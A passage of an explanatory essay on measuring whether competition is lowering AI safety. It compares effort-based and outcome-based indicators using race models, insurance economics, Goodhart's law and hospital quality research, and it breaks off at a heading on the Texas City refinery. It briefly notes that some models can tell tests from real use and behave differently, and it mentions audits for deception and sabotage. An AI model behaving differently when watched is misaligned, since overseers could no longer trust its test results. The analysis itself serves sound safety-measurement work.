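# Process and Outcome Indicators of Declining AI Safety

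## What the two kinds of indicator measure

A process indicator measures what an AI developer does or spends for safety, such as days of testing, published documentation or safety staff. An outcome indicator measures how safe the resulting system proves to be, in tests or in use. People who argue that competition is lowering AI safety standards cite both kinds, often together, but the two can diverge. For example, a developer may cut its testing time and still release a model that is harder to misuse than the last one.

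The argument is about frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that rank among the most capable of their time. The best-known families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card (also called a model card), which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Many developers also have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Safeguards include training and filters that should stop a model from helping someone, say, make a weapon or commit fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works across many harmful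 requests.

### Where the distinction comes from

*Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966, reprinted 2005), by the health-care researcher Avedis Donabedian, described three approaches to judging the quality of a doctor's work. An assessor can examine structure, process or outcome. Structure is the setting, including equipment, staff qualifications and organisation. Process is the care itself, such as whether the doctor took a full history, ordered suitable tests, justified the diagnosis and operated competently. Outcome is what happened to the patient. Ayanian and Markel (2016) noted that these three categories still informed efforts to improve care.

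Donabedian regarded outcomes as the "ultimate validators" of care, but gave several reasons to be careful with them. Patients recover or die for many reasons besides their treatment. Some results take decades to appear. A bad result does not show which step went wrong. Outcomes also depend on both what medicine can achieve and how well the doctor applied it. Process measures show more directly whether a doctor practises properly, but using them means assuming that the approved practices help patients. Judging care by its structure requires a larger assumption, that good staff and equipment lead to good care, and Donabedian thought the evidence for that link was often thin. Researchers have since tested such assumptions in hospitals and industrial plants.

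Most of this also applies to AI. A model may resist jailbreaks because its developer worked hard on it or because the whole field has learned better techniques, and only the first reason is evidence of the developer's standards. The distinction between structure and process matters less for AI. Staff, budgets and testing are all safety effort (the time, people, computing power and money a developer spends on making a system safe and checking that it is), so they all count as process indicators.

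Engineers who run dangerous plants use a similar pair of terms, "leading" and "lagging". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace regulator, explained them in *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide for the chemical industry. ("Process" in that title means chemical processing.) Leading indicators are routine checks on whether staff are carrying out key activities as intended, and the guide describes them as measures of process or inputs. Lagging indicators show that a desired safety outcome was not achieved. HSE recommends using one of each for every important control, which it calls "dual assurance".

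The distinction between leading and lagging indicators does not quite match the one between process and outcome indicators. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2009) separated three measures in the guide's own examples: the share of alarm tests that staff complete on schedule, the share of alarms that fail when tested, and the number that fail in actual use. Failures in use are lagging on any reading, but the guide treats failures in testing as leading in one part and lagging in another. Under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, leading indicators can include the number of low-confidence classifications, as *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains. That number measures the machine's performance rather than its maker's effort. A jailbreak test is likewise a leading indicator,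 because it may give early warning of crime, and an outcome indicator, because it measures the product of the developer's work.

### Tested outcomes and realised harm

Hopkins separates failures in testing from failures in use, which suggests dividing AI outcomes the same way. A tested outcome is one measured under test conditions. The most common are the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that produce the forbidden output, and the harmful-output rate, which is the share of a model's responses that assessors judge harmful when it is given a stated set of requests. Both rates are proxies for harm, since nobody loses money when a researcher gets a model to draft a scam.

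Realised harm is damage that happens in the world, such as a crime committed with a model's help. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, reserves the term "AI incident" for events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment (Perset and Aranda, 2024, *Defining AI incidents and related terms*). An event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss, is an "AI hazard". So a fraud carried out with a chatbot is an incident, while a working jailbreak posted on a forum but not used is a hazard. Hopkins's failures in use would include some incidents and some hazards, and a tally that mixes the two can rise without anyone suffering more harm.

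Tested outcomes are quick to measure, since a laboratory can run the same attacks on this year's model and last year's within days. But the test may not resemble real use, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. They describe a study of language models fine-tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Some models can also tell a test from real use, and may behave differently in each.

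Realised harm has no such gap, but it is hard to count. HSE points out that chance alone often decides whether a system failure ends in a minor upset or a catastrophe. Hopkins argues that a count is useful only where events happen often enough to yield a meaningful rate, and that one accident after years without any does not prove that safety has declined. A rate also needs a denominator, which for AI is exposure, meaning how much people use a system and for what. If recorded harms double while use triples, the rate has fallen by a third.

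Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, has proposed judging AI as the public judges airlines, by how long they go without a crash. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes his complaint that society tolerates significant AI failures but not commercial airline crashes. This measure works for airlines because somebody counts the flights and crashes are hard to hide. For most AI risks, however, Bengio and colleagues found only limited systematic data on how common or severe the harms are.

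### Sorting the measures

The table below sorts the measures that come up most often in the AI debate into process and outcome indicators. The last column gives something other than a change in safety standards that could affect each measure.

| Measure | Kind | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Days of testing before release | Process | Faster, automated tests |
| Safety staff and their computing power | Process | Reorganisation or new job titles |
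| Publication date of the system card | Process, as a record | Legal review, publicity plans |
| Outside graders' score for a safety framework | Process, on paper | Better drafting, new scoring rules |
| Pledge to pause | A promise, not yet process | A revision of the text |
| Dangerous-capability score | Hazard, so neither kind | A more capable model |
| Red-teaming: hours spent / flaws found | Process / tested outcome | Cheaper labour / a harder search |
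| Bug bounty: sums on offer / flaws reported | Process / tested outcome | Marketing / more participants |
| Attack success rate | Tested outcome | The choice of attacks |
| Harmful-output rate | Tested outcome | The choice of requests and judge |
| Recorded crimes and accidents | Realised harm | Exposure, better reporting |

In 2023 Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, stress in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections, and that earlier versions had contained an escape clause for cases where rivals went ahead without equivalent protections. The written standard was therefore weakened while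 practice stayed the same. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, but that is a forecast about conduct. Written commitments can also change quickly. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

Graders have to score such pledges by their wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the AI developer Magic 25% for its policy on halting development, because the policy mentioned delay or a pause "in the worst case" without an explicit threshold. The promises of September 2026 are even vaguer. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another, and Huamani and Chan noted that the proposals depend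 on the companies collaborating and, to some extent, on government regulation. The proposals will provide a process indicator once a lab holds back a model and someone can record the length of the delay.

A dangerous-capability score measures hazard, the potential to cause harm, such as what a model could contribute to a biological weapon if nothing stopped it. The score tends to rise as models become more capable, whatever the developer's standards, so treating it as a safety score is an easy mistake. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company can therefore no longer use those tests to argue strongly that the risk is low, though passing them does not establish that the risk is high. The corresponding process indicators are whether a developer runs such tests and how it responds to the results.

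Red-teaming, in which a team attacks a system to find its flaws, yields both kinds of indicator, as Hopkins's alarm tests do. Hours spent are a process indicator, and flaws found are tested outcomes. The number of flaws may rise because the model is worse or because the search is better, so the count means little without the hours. A bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for flaws they report, also yields both. Anthropic's bounty has had hundreds of participants, and the company aims to develop a red-teaming method, probably with much automation, that surpasses their combined contributions. If it succeeds, the number of participants could fall while the search improves.

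A system card that appears weeks after the model may mean that testing was unfinished at release, or that testing finished on time and only the writing was late. Donabedian raised the same problem with hospital files, where an assessor may be rating the record rather than the care. He would not have excused the delay, since keeping records is part of good practice. But separating poor recording from poor care takes another source, such as direct observation in hospitals, or insiders or outside testers in AI.

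Machine-learning researchers use "process versus outcome supervision" for a different distinction, between training a model by checking its reasoning steps and training it by checking only its final results.

### Three claims in one

Bengio and colleagues define a race to the bottom as a situation in which competitors, each seeking an edge over the others, keep cutting back on safety measures, quality or oversight. Showing that the AI industry is in one requires separate evidence that standards fell, that they fell across developers, and that competition caused the fall.

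Writers often assert all three at once. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which argues for compulsory insurance of frontier developers, states without qualification that competition "is driving a race to the bottom". Its support includes press reporting and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority, up from 68% the year before. The survey is decent evidence that experts think the level of effort is too low, but it cannot show that the level has dropped.

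Showing that standards fell requires comparing the same measure, for the same companies, under the same scoring rules, at both dates. Researchers who study regulation have long distinguished low standards from falling ones. The title of a 1999 paper by Porter on trade and pollution standards, cited in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), contrasts a "race to the bottom" with being "stuck at the bottom". Rivals may keep one another's standards low for years without any of them lowering their own. What counts as a fall is also a matter of judgement. Three weeks of testing may have been ample for a chatbot but too little for a model that can break into computer systems, in which case a developer lowers its standard by keeping the same schedule.

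Showing that safety is declining across developers requires data from several companies, because one company may cut its safety staff after a change of management or a bad year. The assessment also has to account for improvements. Anthropic says it hoped its safety framework would start a "race to the top", and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Competitors evidently copy each other's safety improvements too, at least in their written policies.

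Causation is the hardest of the three to establish. Testing time may shrink because tools improved, money ran short or a government stopped asking for tests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the proposed mechanism. One company cuts its safety investment, the others come under pressure to match it, and all end up spending less than they would like while their relative positions hardly change. Formal models specify the conditions under which this should happen. Laboratory participants behaved similarly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). They responded to their opponent's earlier choices and were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. It is an open question how far this extends from a simplified game to companies, which have reputations and legal risks to consider.

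Testimony from the industry supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories are well placed to know about the pressure, but the statement does not report that any company cut its testing or weakened a safeguard. Anthropic's change of policy comes closer to a documented case of competition weakening safety. According to Williams and Freund, the company argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down to put protections in place while others did not. This is unusually direct evidence of cause, because the developer itself cited its rivals as the reason for weakening a commitment. However, that commitment was about future models, and the protections already in force remained.

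## What theory predicts for each kind of indicator

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of a safety race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). A team's score is its capability minus its precaution, so any increase in precaution slows the team by the same amount. The team with the highest score wins, and its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

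A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its precaution by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × enmity, so the cut brings a gain of ε × s × enmity / μ. It also brings a loss of ε/n, because the team might have won anyway and would now win with a more dangerous system. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives

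s = μ / (n × enmity)

or complete precaution if the right-hand side exceeds 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. A larger μ makes the race safer, because capability then decides the winner and a team gains little by cutting corners.

Knowing more about rivals usually raises the chance of disaster. If every team knows every team's capability, the strongest team wins, and its precaution equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity. In the example above, the chance of disaster rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five. But extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. At an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, the formula gives a 3% chance of disaster with two teams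 and 1.3% with five.

### What the race model implies for measurement

This model uses one number for both precaution and the chance of avoiding disaster. It therefore assumes that safety falls whenever precaution falls, so process and outcome indicators cannot diverge.

The equations also give a level of precaution, not a trend. Armstrong and colleagues describe each team trimming its precautions in response to the others, but they calculate only the level at which the trimming stops. Teams could start at that level and stay there, so for precaution to fall over time, something else has to change, such as the number of teams or the size of the lead. The most testable prediction is that the front-runner's safety effort should shrink as its rivals catch up.

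Laboratory evidence supports part of this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Participants tended to follow an opponent's unsafe choice, and this result held across the statistical models. The effect of being ahead was weaker and reached significance in only one of the two fullest models. Both results come from exploratory analysis. Contrary to the preregistered predictions, participants were not more careful when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% rather than 60%, or when they personally disliked risk.

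A race can make catastrophe more likely without reducing safety budgets. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) fixes each lab's safety research at 5% of its computing power and lets the labs choose only how much to spend on capability research. Safety knowledge accumulates monthly, and a year of it cuts the later danger to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common limit on research stretches this period to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

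Those figures are illustrative, since Gan took the 75% from another group's worked example and chose other inputs to fit it. But the scenario shows a gap in process indicators. Someone tracking the share of computing power that labs devote to safety would record 5% in both cases and miss the race. Raising every lab's share to 25% would still leave a 54% chance of catastrophe, because the labs would have little time to learn. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed, so in the model it does not slow the race.

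Rapid progress in safety research does not show that a race has ended. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that choose how fast to develop while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. Under one simple assumption about how danger grows, it can still be an equilibrium for both firms to race at full speed even if the threshold rises almost as fast as they can develop.

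### Why competition might raise safety

In the opposing theory, safety is part of a product's quality if customers value it, so a company that offers safer products can charge more or win business from its rivals. Insurers may also encourage safety by charging careless companies higher premiums.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, reviews the economics of companies' incentives to prevent harm. These incentives depend mainly on who gets hurt. A customer who gets bad advice from a chatbot can switch to another one, and in the simplest economic models this threat gives companies about the right incentive to be careful. But if a criminal uses a model to empty a bystander's bank account, the bystander isn't a customer and can't switch. Companies take care to prevent harm to bystanders mainly because the law makes them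 pay for it.

Even where customers are concerned, companies will invest too little in safety if buyers can't see how safe a product is. Safety research costs about the same however many people use the product, so when more competitors leave each company with fewer sales, each earns a smaller return on that research. But when products are close substitutes, companies may try to win customers from one another by being safer, and may even spend more on safety than it is worth.

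Tsoy (2026) models this last effect in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. Several companies, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots, buy access to one provider's language model. Each agency bears the cost of its own chatbot's mistakes and can pay for extra safety training. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. As a result, the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit.

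Competition pushes safety upwards here, but the result is narrow. Although agencies can invest more than the joint optimum, adding more of them reduces each one's profits and can lower total safety investment. The provider, whose position resembles a frontier developer's, may invest too little because its customers keep part of the benefit. Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophic risks.

Insurance could in principle cover the harms that customers ignore. An insurer can inspect a company, set conditions and refuse cover. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. Insurance matters most when a company could cause more damage than it could pay for, because the company has little reason to worry about damage beyond that limit. A premium makes it pay for the risk in advance.

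So far, however, many insurers are trying to avoid AI risk. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) described growing interest in standard clauses that exclude generative AI from business liability policies. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked US state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damages, and the regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers's *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026).

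The retreat may be temporary. A lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal expects some insurers to charge for the risk instead of excluding it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policies to help an AI insurance market develop. An uninsured company also has more of its own money at stake, which gives it a reason to be careful, at least for losses too small to bankrupt it. For catastrophes, though, Trout doubts that insurers will act as private regulators unless governments require frontier developers to buy cover.

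### Rinehart's argument and the reply

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (American Enterprise Institute), argues that pressure to release new models has given companies a strong incentive to build better tools for alignment, meaning getting models to behave as their developers intend. This version of the optimistic case doesn't rely on customers or insurers. Its main example is Petri, an automated auditor that uses realistic scenarios to try to provoke deception, sabotage and other misconduct in a model. A second model scores the results, and these scores improved substantially during 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

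Rinehart also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that societies learn what is safe through trial and error and cannot work it all out beforehand. On this view, a company that keeps releasing and auditing models learns things that a more hesitant company would not. Rinehart accepts that the trend may not continue as models become more capable.

Rinehart's argument began as an answer to someone in a Chicago audience who worried that competition would lead companies to skimp on testing. The worry was about process, but Rinehart answered with test results, which measure outcomes. Both could be right, since companies might test less and still get better scores. The evidence that competition caused the better scores is also weak. Rinehart calls xAI "a different story altogether", yet xAI competes in the same market. A company with no rivals might also have built an automated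 auditor, because it saves labour.

Bengio and colleagues point out that companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many victims of AI are not its users. People depicted in fake intimate images are one example.

Both theories can be true, but for different harms. Competition would then strengthen the safeguards that paying customers notice, such as those against bad advice or offensive replies, while weakening work on rare disasters and harm to outsiders. An index that averaged all of these could stay flat as these changes offset each other.

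### When effort, test results and harm diverge

To allow effort to fall while safety improves, a model has to treat them as separate quantities. A simple way to do this is

expected harm = exposure × severity × chance that safeguards fail

where the chance of failure is exp(−a·e). Here e is safety effort and a is its productivity, or how much protection each unit of effort buys. The exponential form means that each extra unit removes the same share of the remaining failures: 18% when a is 0.2, and 33% when a is 0.4. Gan uses the same form for the effect of safety knowledge on danger.

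Suppose a developer cuts its effort from 10 to 7 while better techniques double productivity. Over the same period, its models become more widely used and more powerful, so the product of exposure and severity triples.

| Quantity | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort (e) | 10 | 7 | down 30% |
| Productivity (a) | 0.2 | 0.4 | doubled |
| Chance that safeguards fail | 13.5% | 6.1% | down 55% |
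| Exposure × severity | 1 | 3 | tripled |
| Expected harm | 0.135 | 0.182 | up 35% |

In this case, accurate measurements would show fewer safety staff and more damage in the world, but also a model that had become safer under laboratory attacks.

With better techniques and effort still at 10, safeguards would have failed only 1.8% of the time, and expected harm would have fallen by 59%. Cutting effort made expected harm more than three times as large as it would otherwise have been, but comparing failure rates before and after the cut does not reveal this because the techniques also improved.

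Whether the developer lowered its standards depends on the stakes. Suppose each unit of effort costs the same, and that at the start the tenth unit prevented just enough harm to justify its cost. If productivity had doubled and nothing else had changed, a developer applying the same test would have cut its effort to 6.7. That is almost the same cut as in the example, and efficiency alone would have explained it. But exposure times severity also tripled, which raises the effort justified under the test to about 9.5. A developer that chooses 7 is acting as if it bore only 37% of the harm. Competition could produce that result, but so could weak liability law, even without rivals.

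A tester can work out only a multiplied by e from the failure rate. This product rose from 2 to 2.8 in the example, but the tester cannot tell how much of the rise came from effort and how much from technique. If the tester also measures effort, dividing the product by it gives productivity. Totals of realised harm are also ambiguous, because harm per use fell by 55% if all the growth came from wider use, but rose by 35% if it all came from more powerful models.

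The formula is much simpler than reality. Attackers learn, so productivity can fall as well as rise, and people may use a model for riskier tasks because it seems safe.

### How long it takes to count disasters

Expected harm is an average over possible outcomes, and a rare disaster may not occur for decades. Suppose a catastrophe has the same chance, p, of happening each year. The probability of n years without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If p were higher, the probability of n years without a catastrophe would be below 5%.

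For short records, the rule slightly overstates the limits, but the exact limits are still high. Ten years without a catastrophe rule out only yearly chances above 26%, and four years, about the time since ChatGPT's release, rule out only those above 53%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 years without a catastrophe. If a race to the bottom had raised the yearly chance from 1% to 10%, four years would still most likely pass without a catastrophe.

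Detecting a smaller change takes far longer than any AI company has existed. To tell a 1% yearly chance of disaster from a 3% chance, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm and at least an 80% chance of noticing the higher rate, an observer would need 301 years of records, by exact calculation. The observer would expect about three disasters in that time at the lower rate and nine at the higher one, and would conclude that the higher rate applied if there were seven or more. Pooling records from ten similar developers would reduce the wait to about 30 years, provided that their disasters were independent.

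Some kinds of realised harm do not have this problem. If criminals commit a thousand frauds a month with a model's help, a rise to three thousand will show up quickly, as long as victims report them. Tests do not have this problem either, because each attempt counts as a trial. A laboratory can make 300 attacks in an afternoon, and if all of them fail, the rule of three puts the success rate below about 1%. But that limit applies only to the kinds of attack the laboratory tried.

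### What happens when developers know the measure

Tests are quick, but their results are easier to manipulate. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain one way this happens. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Teachers might work as hard as before, or harder, but on different things.

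In the formal model, a worker divides effort between tasks and receives a fixed wage plus a bonus that depends on measured results. The worker puts effort into each task until the extra pay no longer justifies the extra effort. If two tasks are equally tiring per hour and only one earns a bonus, the worker spends every hour on that one. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a building contractor whose client can measure punctuality but not attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract has no bonus for punctuality. This result holds only if people are willing to do some work without a bonus.

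In the case of AI, the developer is the worker, and customers, regulators and the press provide the rewards. If graders score published documents and outsiders can't see how well a company monitors its own systems, the model predicts better documents and less monitoring. If buyers compare AI models on one set of jailbreaks, developers will concentrate on blocking those. A developer might do this without intending to deceive, since its staff have limited time and one task brings more credit.

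Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a bonus for a measured task also helps an unmeasured one when work on the first makes the second easier. For example, a filter that a company builds to pass a test on weapons questions may also stop real criminals. It is therefore useful to ask of any score whether the easiest way to raise it also makes the system safer.

Cheating is a separate problem from shifting effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who passed students the answers to a statewide test in 1989. A developer could similarly train a model on the questions that testers will use.

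As engineers train models to do well on an audit, the score becomes weaker evidence about behaviour outside it. This complicates Rinehart's case for automated auditing. Rinehart values it because it turns alignment into "something like an engineering target", and quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, on the benefits of having a metric to improve against. Engineers do need such a metric, but once they have trained against it, an outsider needs a different test to check whether the improvement is general.

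### Five criteria for judging an indicator

Together, these arguments suggest five things to ask of any indicator of declining safety.

Indicators differ in how soon they would show a fall in standards. A cut in testing time shows up before or at release, if anyone reveals it. Test results take days or weeks. Counts of common crimes take months, and counts of catastrophes are too slow to be useful to a regulator.

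Coverage is how much of the problem an indicator can detect. Measures of effort miss changes in technique and in the stakes. Attack tests miss exposure, severity and any attack the testers did not think of. Realised harm reflects every part of the formula, but only for harms that have already happened and been recorded. Coverage also depends on who is at risk, because competition may protect customers but neglect bystanders.

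An indicator is easiest to game when a developer knows the measure in advance, gains from a good score and can get one without making its system safer. Indicators based on documents or published test questions are obviously vulnerable. Companies will find it harder to fake an absence of victims, although they can dispute reports or keep quiet about incidents only they know about.

An indicator must also be comparable over time, which can conflict with resistance to gaming. Using the same attacks for three years makes the results comparable but gives developers time to train against them. New attacks avoid that problem, but their results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Process measures are also hard to compare over time, since an hour of testing with automated tools may achieve more than an hour did before.

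The last criterion is how well an indicator can show what caused a change in safety. The race model predicts that a developer's choices respond to its rivals, so the most useful indicators record a choice and its date. An observer can then check whether a company shortened its testing just after a competitor announced a launch. Failure rates are less useful for this because they depend on technical progress as well as the developer's choices, and realised harm also depends on how users and criminals behave. Even good records of safety effort will miss a race like Gan's, where labs keep their safety budgets constant and compete by moving faster. Detecting such a race also requires the dates of capability advances.

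## How well process measures predict outcomes in hospitals and industrial plants

Hospitals and chemical plants have recorded both what their staff do and what happens afterwards for much longer than AI developers have, so researchers can check whether hospitals and plants with good process scores have better outcomes.

### Heart-attack care

*Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction* (2006) compared process and outcome measures at 962 American hospitals, using data from 2002 and 2003. The process measures included how often hospitals gave heart-attack patients aspirin and other recommended drugs, how quickly they restored blood flow to the heart, and whether they advised smokers to quit. The outcome was the share of patients aged 66 or over who died within 30 days, adjusted for patients' risk. Some of the process measures correlated with mortality, but together they explained only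 6.0% of the variation in mortality between hospitals.

That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.24. If scores and death rates both follow a bell curve, a hospital with a below-average score will have an above-average death rate 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

*Relationship between Medicare's hospital compare performance measures and mortality rates* (Werner and Bradlow, 2006) covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia at 3,657 hospitals. It used ten measures that hospitals reported to Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. For heart attacks, hospitals at the 75th percentile of performance had 30-day mortality 0.6 percentage points lower than those at the 25th, and one-year mortality 1.2 points lower. The gaps were 0.1 to 0.2 points for heart failure and 0.1 to 0.5 for pneumonia.

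A gap of 0.6 percentage points means 600 lives for every 100,000 patients, which matters a great deal to a health service but is almost useless for judging a single hospital. If about one patient in six dies within 30 days, two hospitals would each have to treat about 60,000 heart attack patients before a difference that small showed up reliably.

The Commonwealth Fund's *The Inverse Relationship Between Mortality Rates and Performance* (2007) describes a study by other researchers in which high scores were associated with 7% to 15% lower odds of death for each of the same three conditions. If one patient in six dies, that is a difference of only 1 to 2 percentage points. Werner and Bradlow found a similar difference, 0.8 to 1.8 points, between hospitals that did well on every heart-attack measure and hospitals that did badly on every one.

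Even these gaps overstate what the measured care achieves. Werner, Bradlow and Asch (2008), in *Hospital Performance Measures and Quality of Care*, used earlier clinical studies to estimate how much the measured treatments should reduce deaths within a year. For most heart-attack measures, the actual gap between hospitals was three times as large as this estimate. Hospitals that reliably give aspirin evidently also do other, unmeasured things well. Two of the five heart-attack measures also suggest this, because they were for drugs that doctors prescribe at discharge, which cannot prevent deaths in hospital.

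A process score can be a useful sign of good care and still be a poor target. A hospital that improved only the measured treatments would get about a third of the benefit suggested by the gap between hospitals. This may help explain why publishing the scores achieved so little. Reason's *Medicare's Public Reporting Initiative Fails to Reduce Mortality* reported on a study that found deaths fell after Medicare began its reporting programme, but only in line with existing trends.

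Researchers still disagree about how strong the link between process measures and outcomes is. *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?*, a systematic review, found 36 relevant studies, and even those with similar methods reached conflicting conclusions. A later British study, *Performance of hospitals according to the ESC ACCA quality indicators*, found that eleven indicators were associated with lower 30-day mortality after a heart attack. Patients who received the most complete care had about 95% lower odds of death than those who received none. Treatment alone is very unlikely to explain such a large difference. Patients who die soon after they arrive have little time to receive treatment, and doctors may withhold some drugs from the frailest. Correlations between the indicators were weak in 39 of 45 pairs.

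### Why the link is weak

When nearly every hospital provides a treatment, differences in how often they provide it can explain few deaths. Suppose a drug saves three of every 100 patients who take it. A hospital that gives it to 98% of patients will save only 0.24 more lives per 100 patients than one that gives it to 90%. But if a hospital cut its rate from 95% to 50%, it would lose another 1.35 patients per 100. A weak correlation between hospitals' treatment rates and death rates therefore does not mean that they could safely stop giving the drug.

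Some of the measures were also only loosely connected to survival. One of the two heart failure measures was whether staff had assessed the patient's heart function, and one of the three pneumonia measures was whether they had measured blood oxygen, neither of which is a treatment. None of the ten covered diagnostic skill or how staff responded when a patient suddenly got worse. Michael Rapp, a Medicare official, argued that the researchers would probably have found larger differences if they had examined all 22 of the programme's measures, according to California Healthline's *Hospital Mortality Rates Differ Little Despite Rankings*.

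Patients also differ, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they know about. Werner and Bradlow relied on administrative data. VA HSR&D, a research service for American veterans' hospitals, pointed out that these data may under-report patients' other illnesses. A hospital that treats sicker people may then seem to provide worse care.

Chance adds to the problem. If a hospital treats 100 heart attacks a year and its true death rate is one in six, it will record between 10 and 24 deaths in about 19 years out of 20.

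### A better test result and more deaths

Measuring something closer to the outcome does not always help. Heart attack survivors who have extra heartbeats that begin in the heart's lower chambers are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors used to prescribe drugs to suppress the extra beats, assuming this would prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that assumption. Researchers selected patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

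NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs tested, had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The two drugs had more than doubled the death rate, from 3.5% to 8.3%. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that suppressing mild extra heartbeats after a heart attack does not improve survival and can increase mortality.

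*The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) noted that drug companies already had records on more than 3,000 patients who had taken these drugs, but that the records gave no sign of the danger. Heart patients often die anyway, so extra deaths are hard to notice without a similar group who did not take the drug. Lists of AI incidents have the same weakness, because they do not show how much harm would have happened without AI.

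Medical researchers call a stand-in for the real outcome a surrogate endpoint. A good surrogate must respond to the treatment and predict the outcome, but the trial showed that this is not enough. The treatment's whole effect on the outcome must also pass through the surrogate. In symbols,

P(death | reading, treatment) = P(death | reading)

For a surrogate measure to be valid, patients with the same reading must die at the same rate whether or not they received the treatment. The count of extra heartbeats failed this condition for the drugs encainide and flecainide, which also harmed the heart in ways the count did not capture. A surrogate that works for one drug may fail for another with different side effects. Researchers can establish that a surrogate is valid only by measuring both it and the real outcome.

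In AI, the attack success rate is a surrogate for misuse. It would be valid if a safeguard affected misuse only by changing that rate. But a developer reassured by a lower rate might release a more powerful model to more people, and misuse could then rise even though the rate was measured accurately. Or criminals might switch to another company's model, so that the rate falls but misuse stays the same.

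### The Texas City refinery

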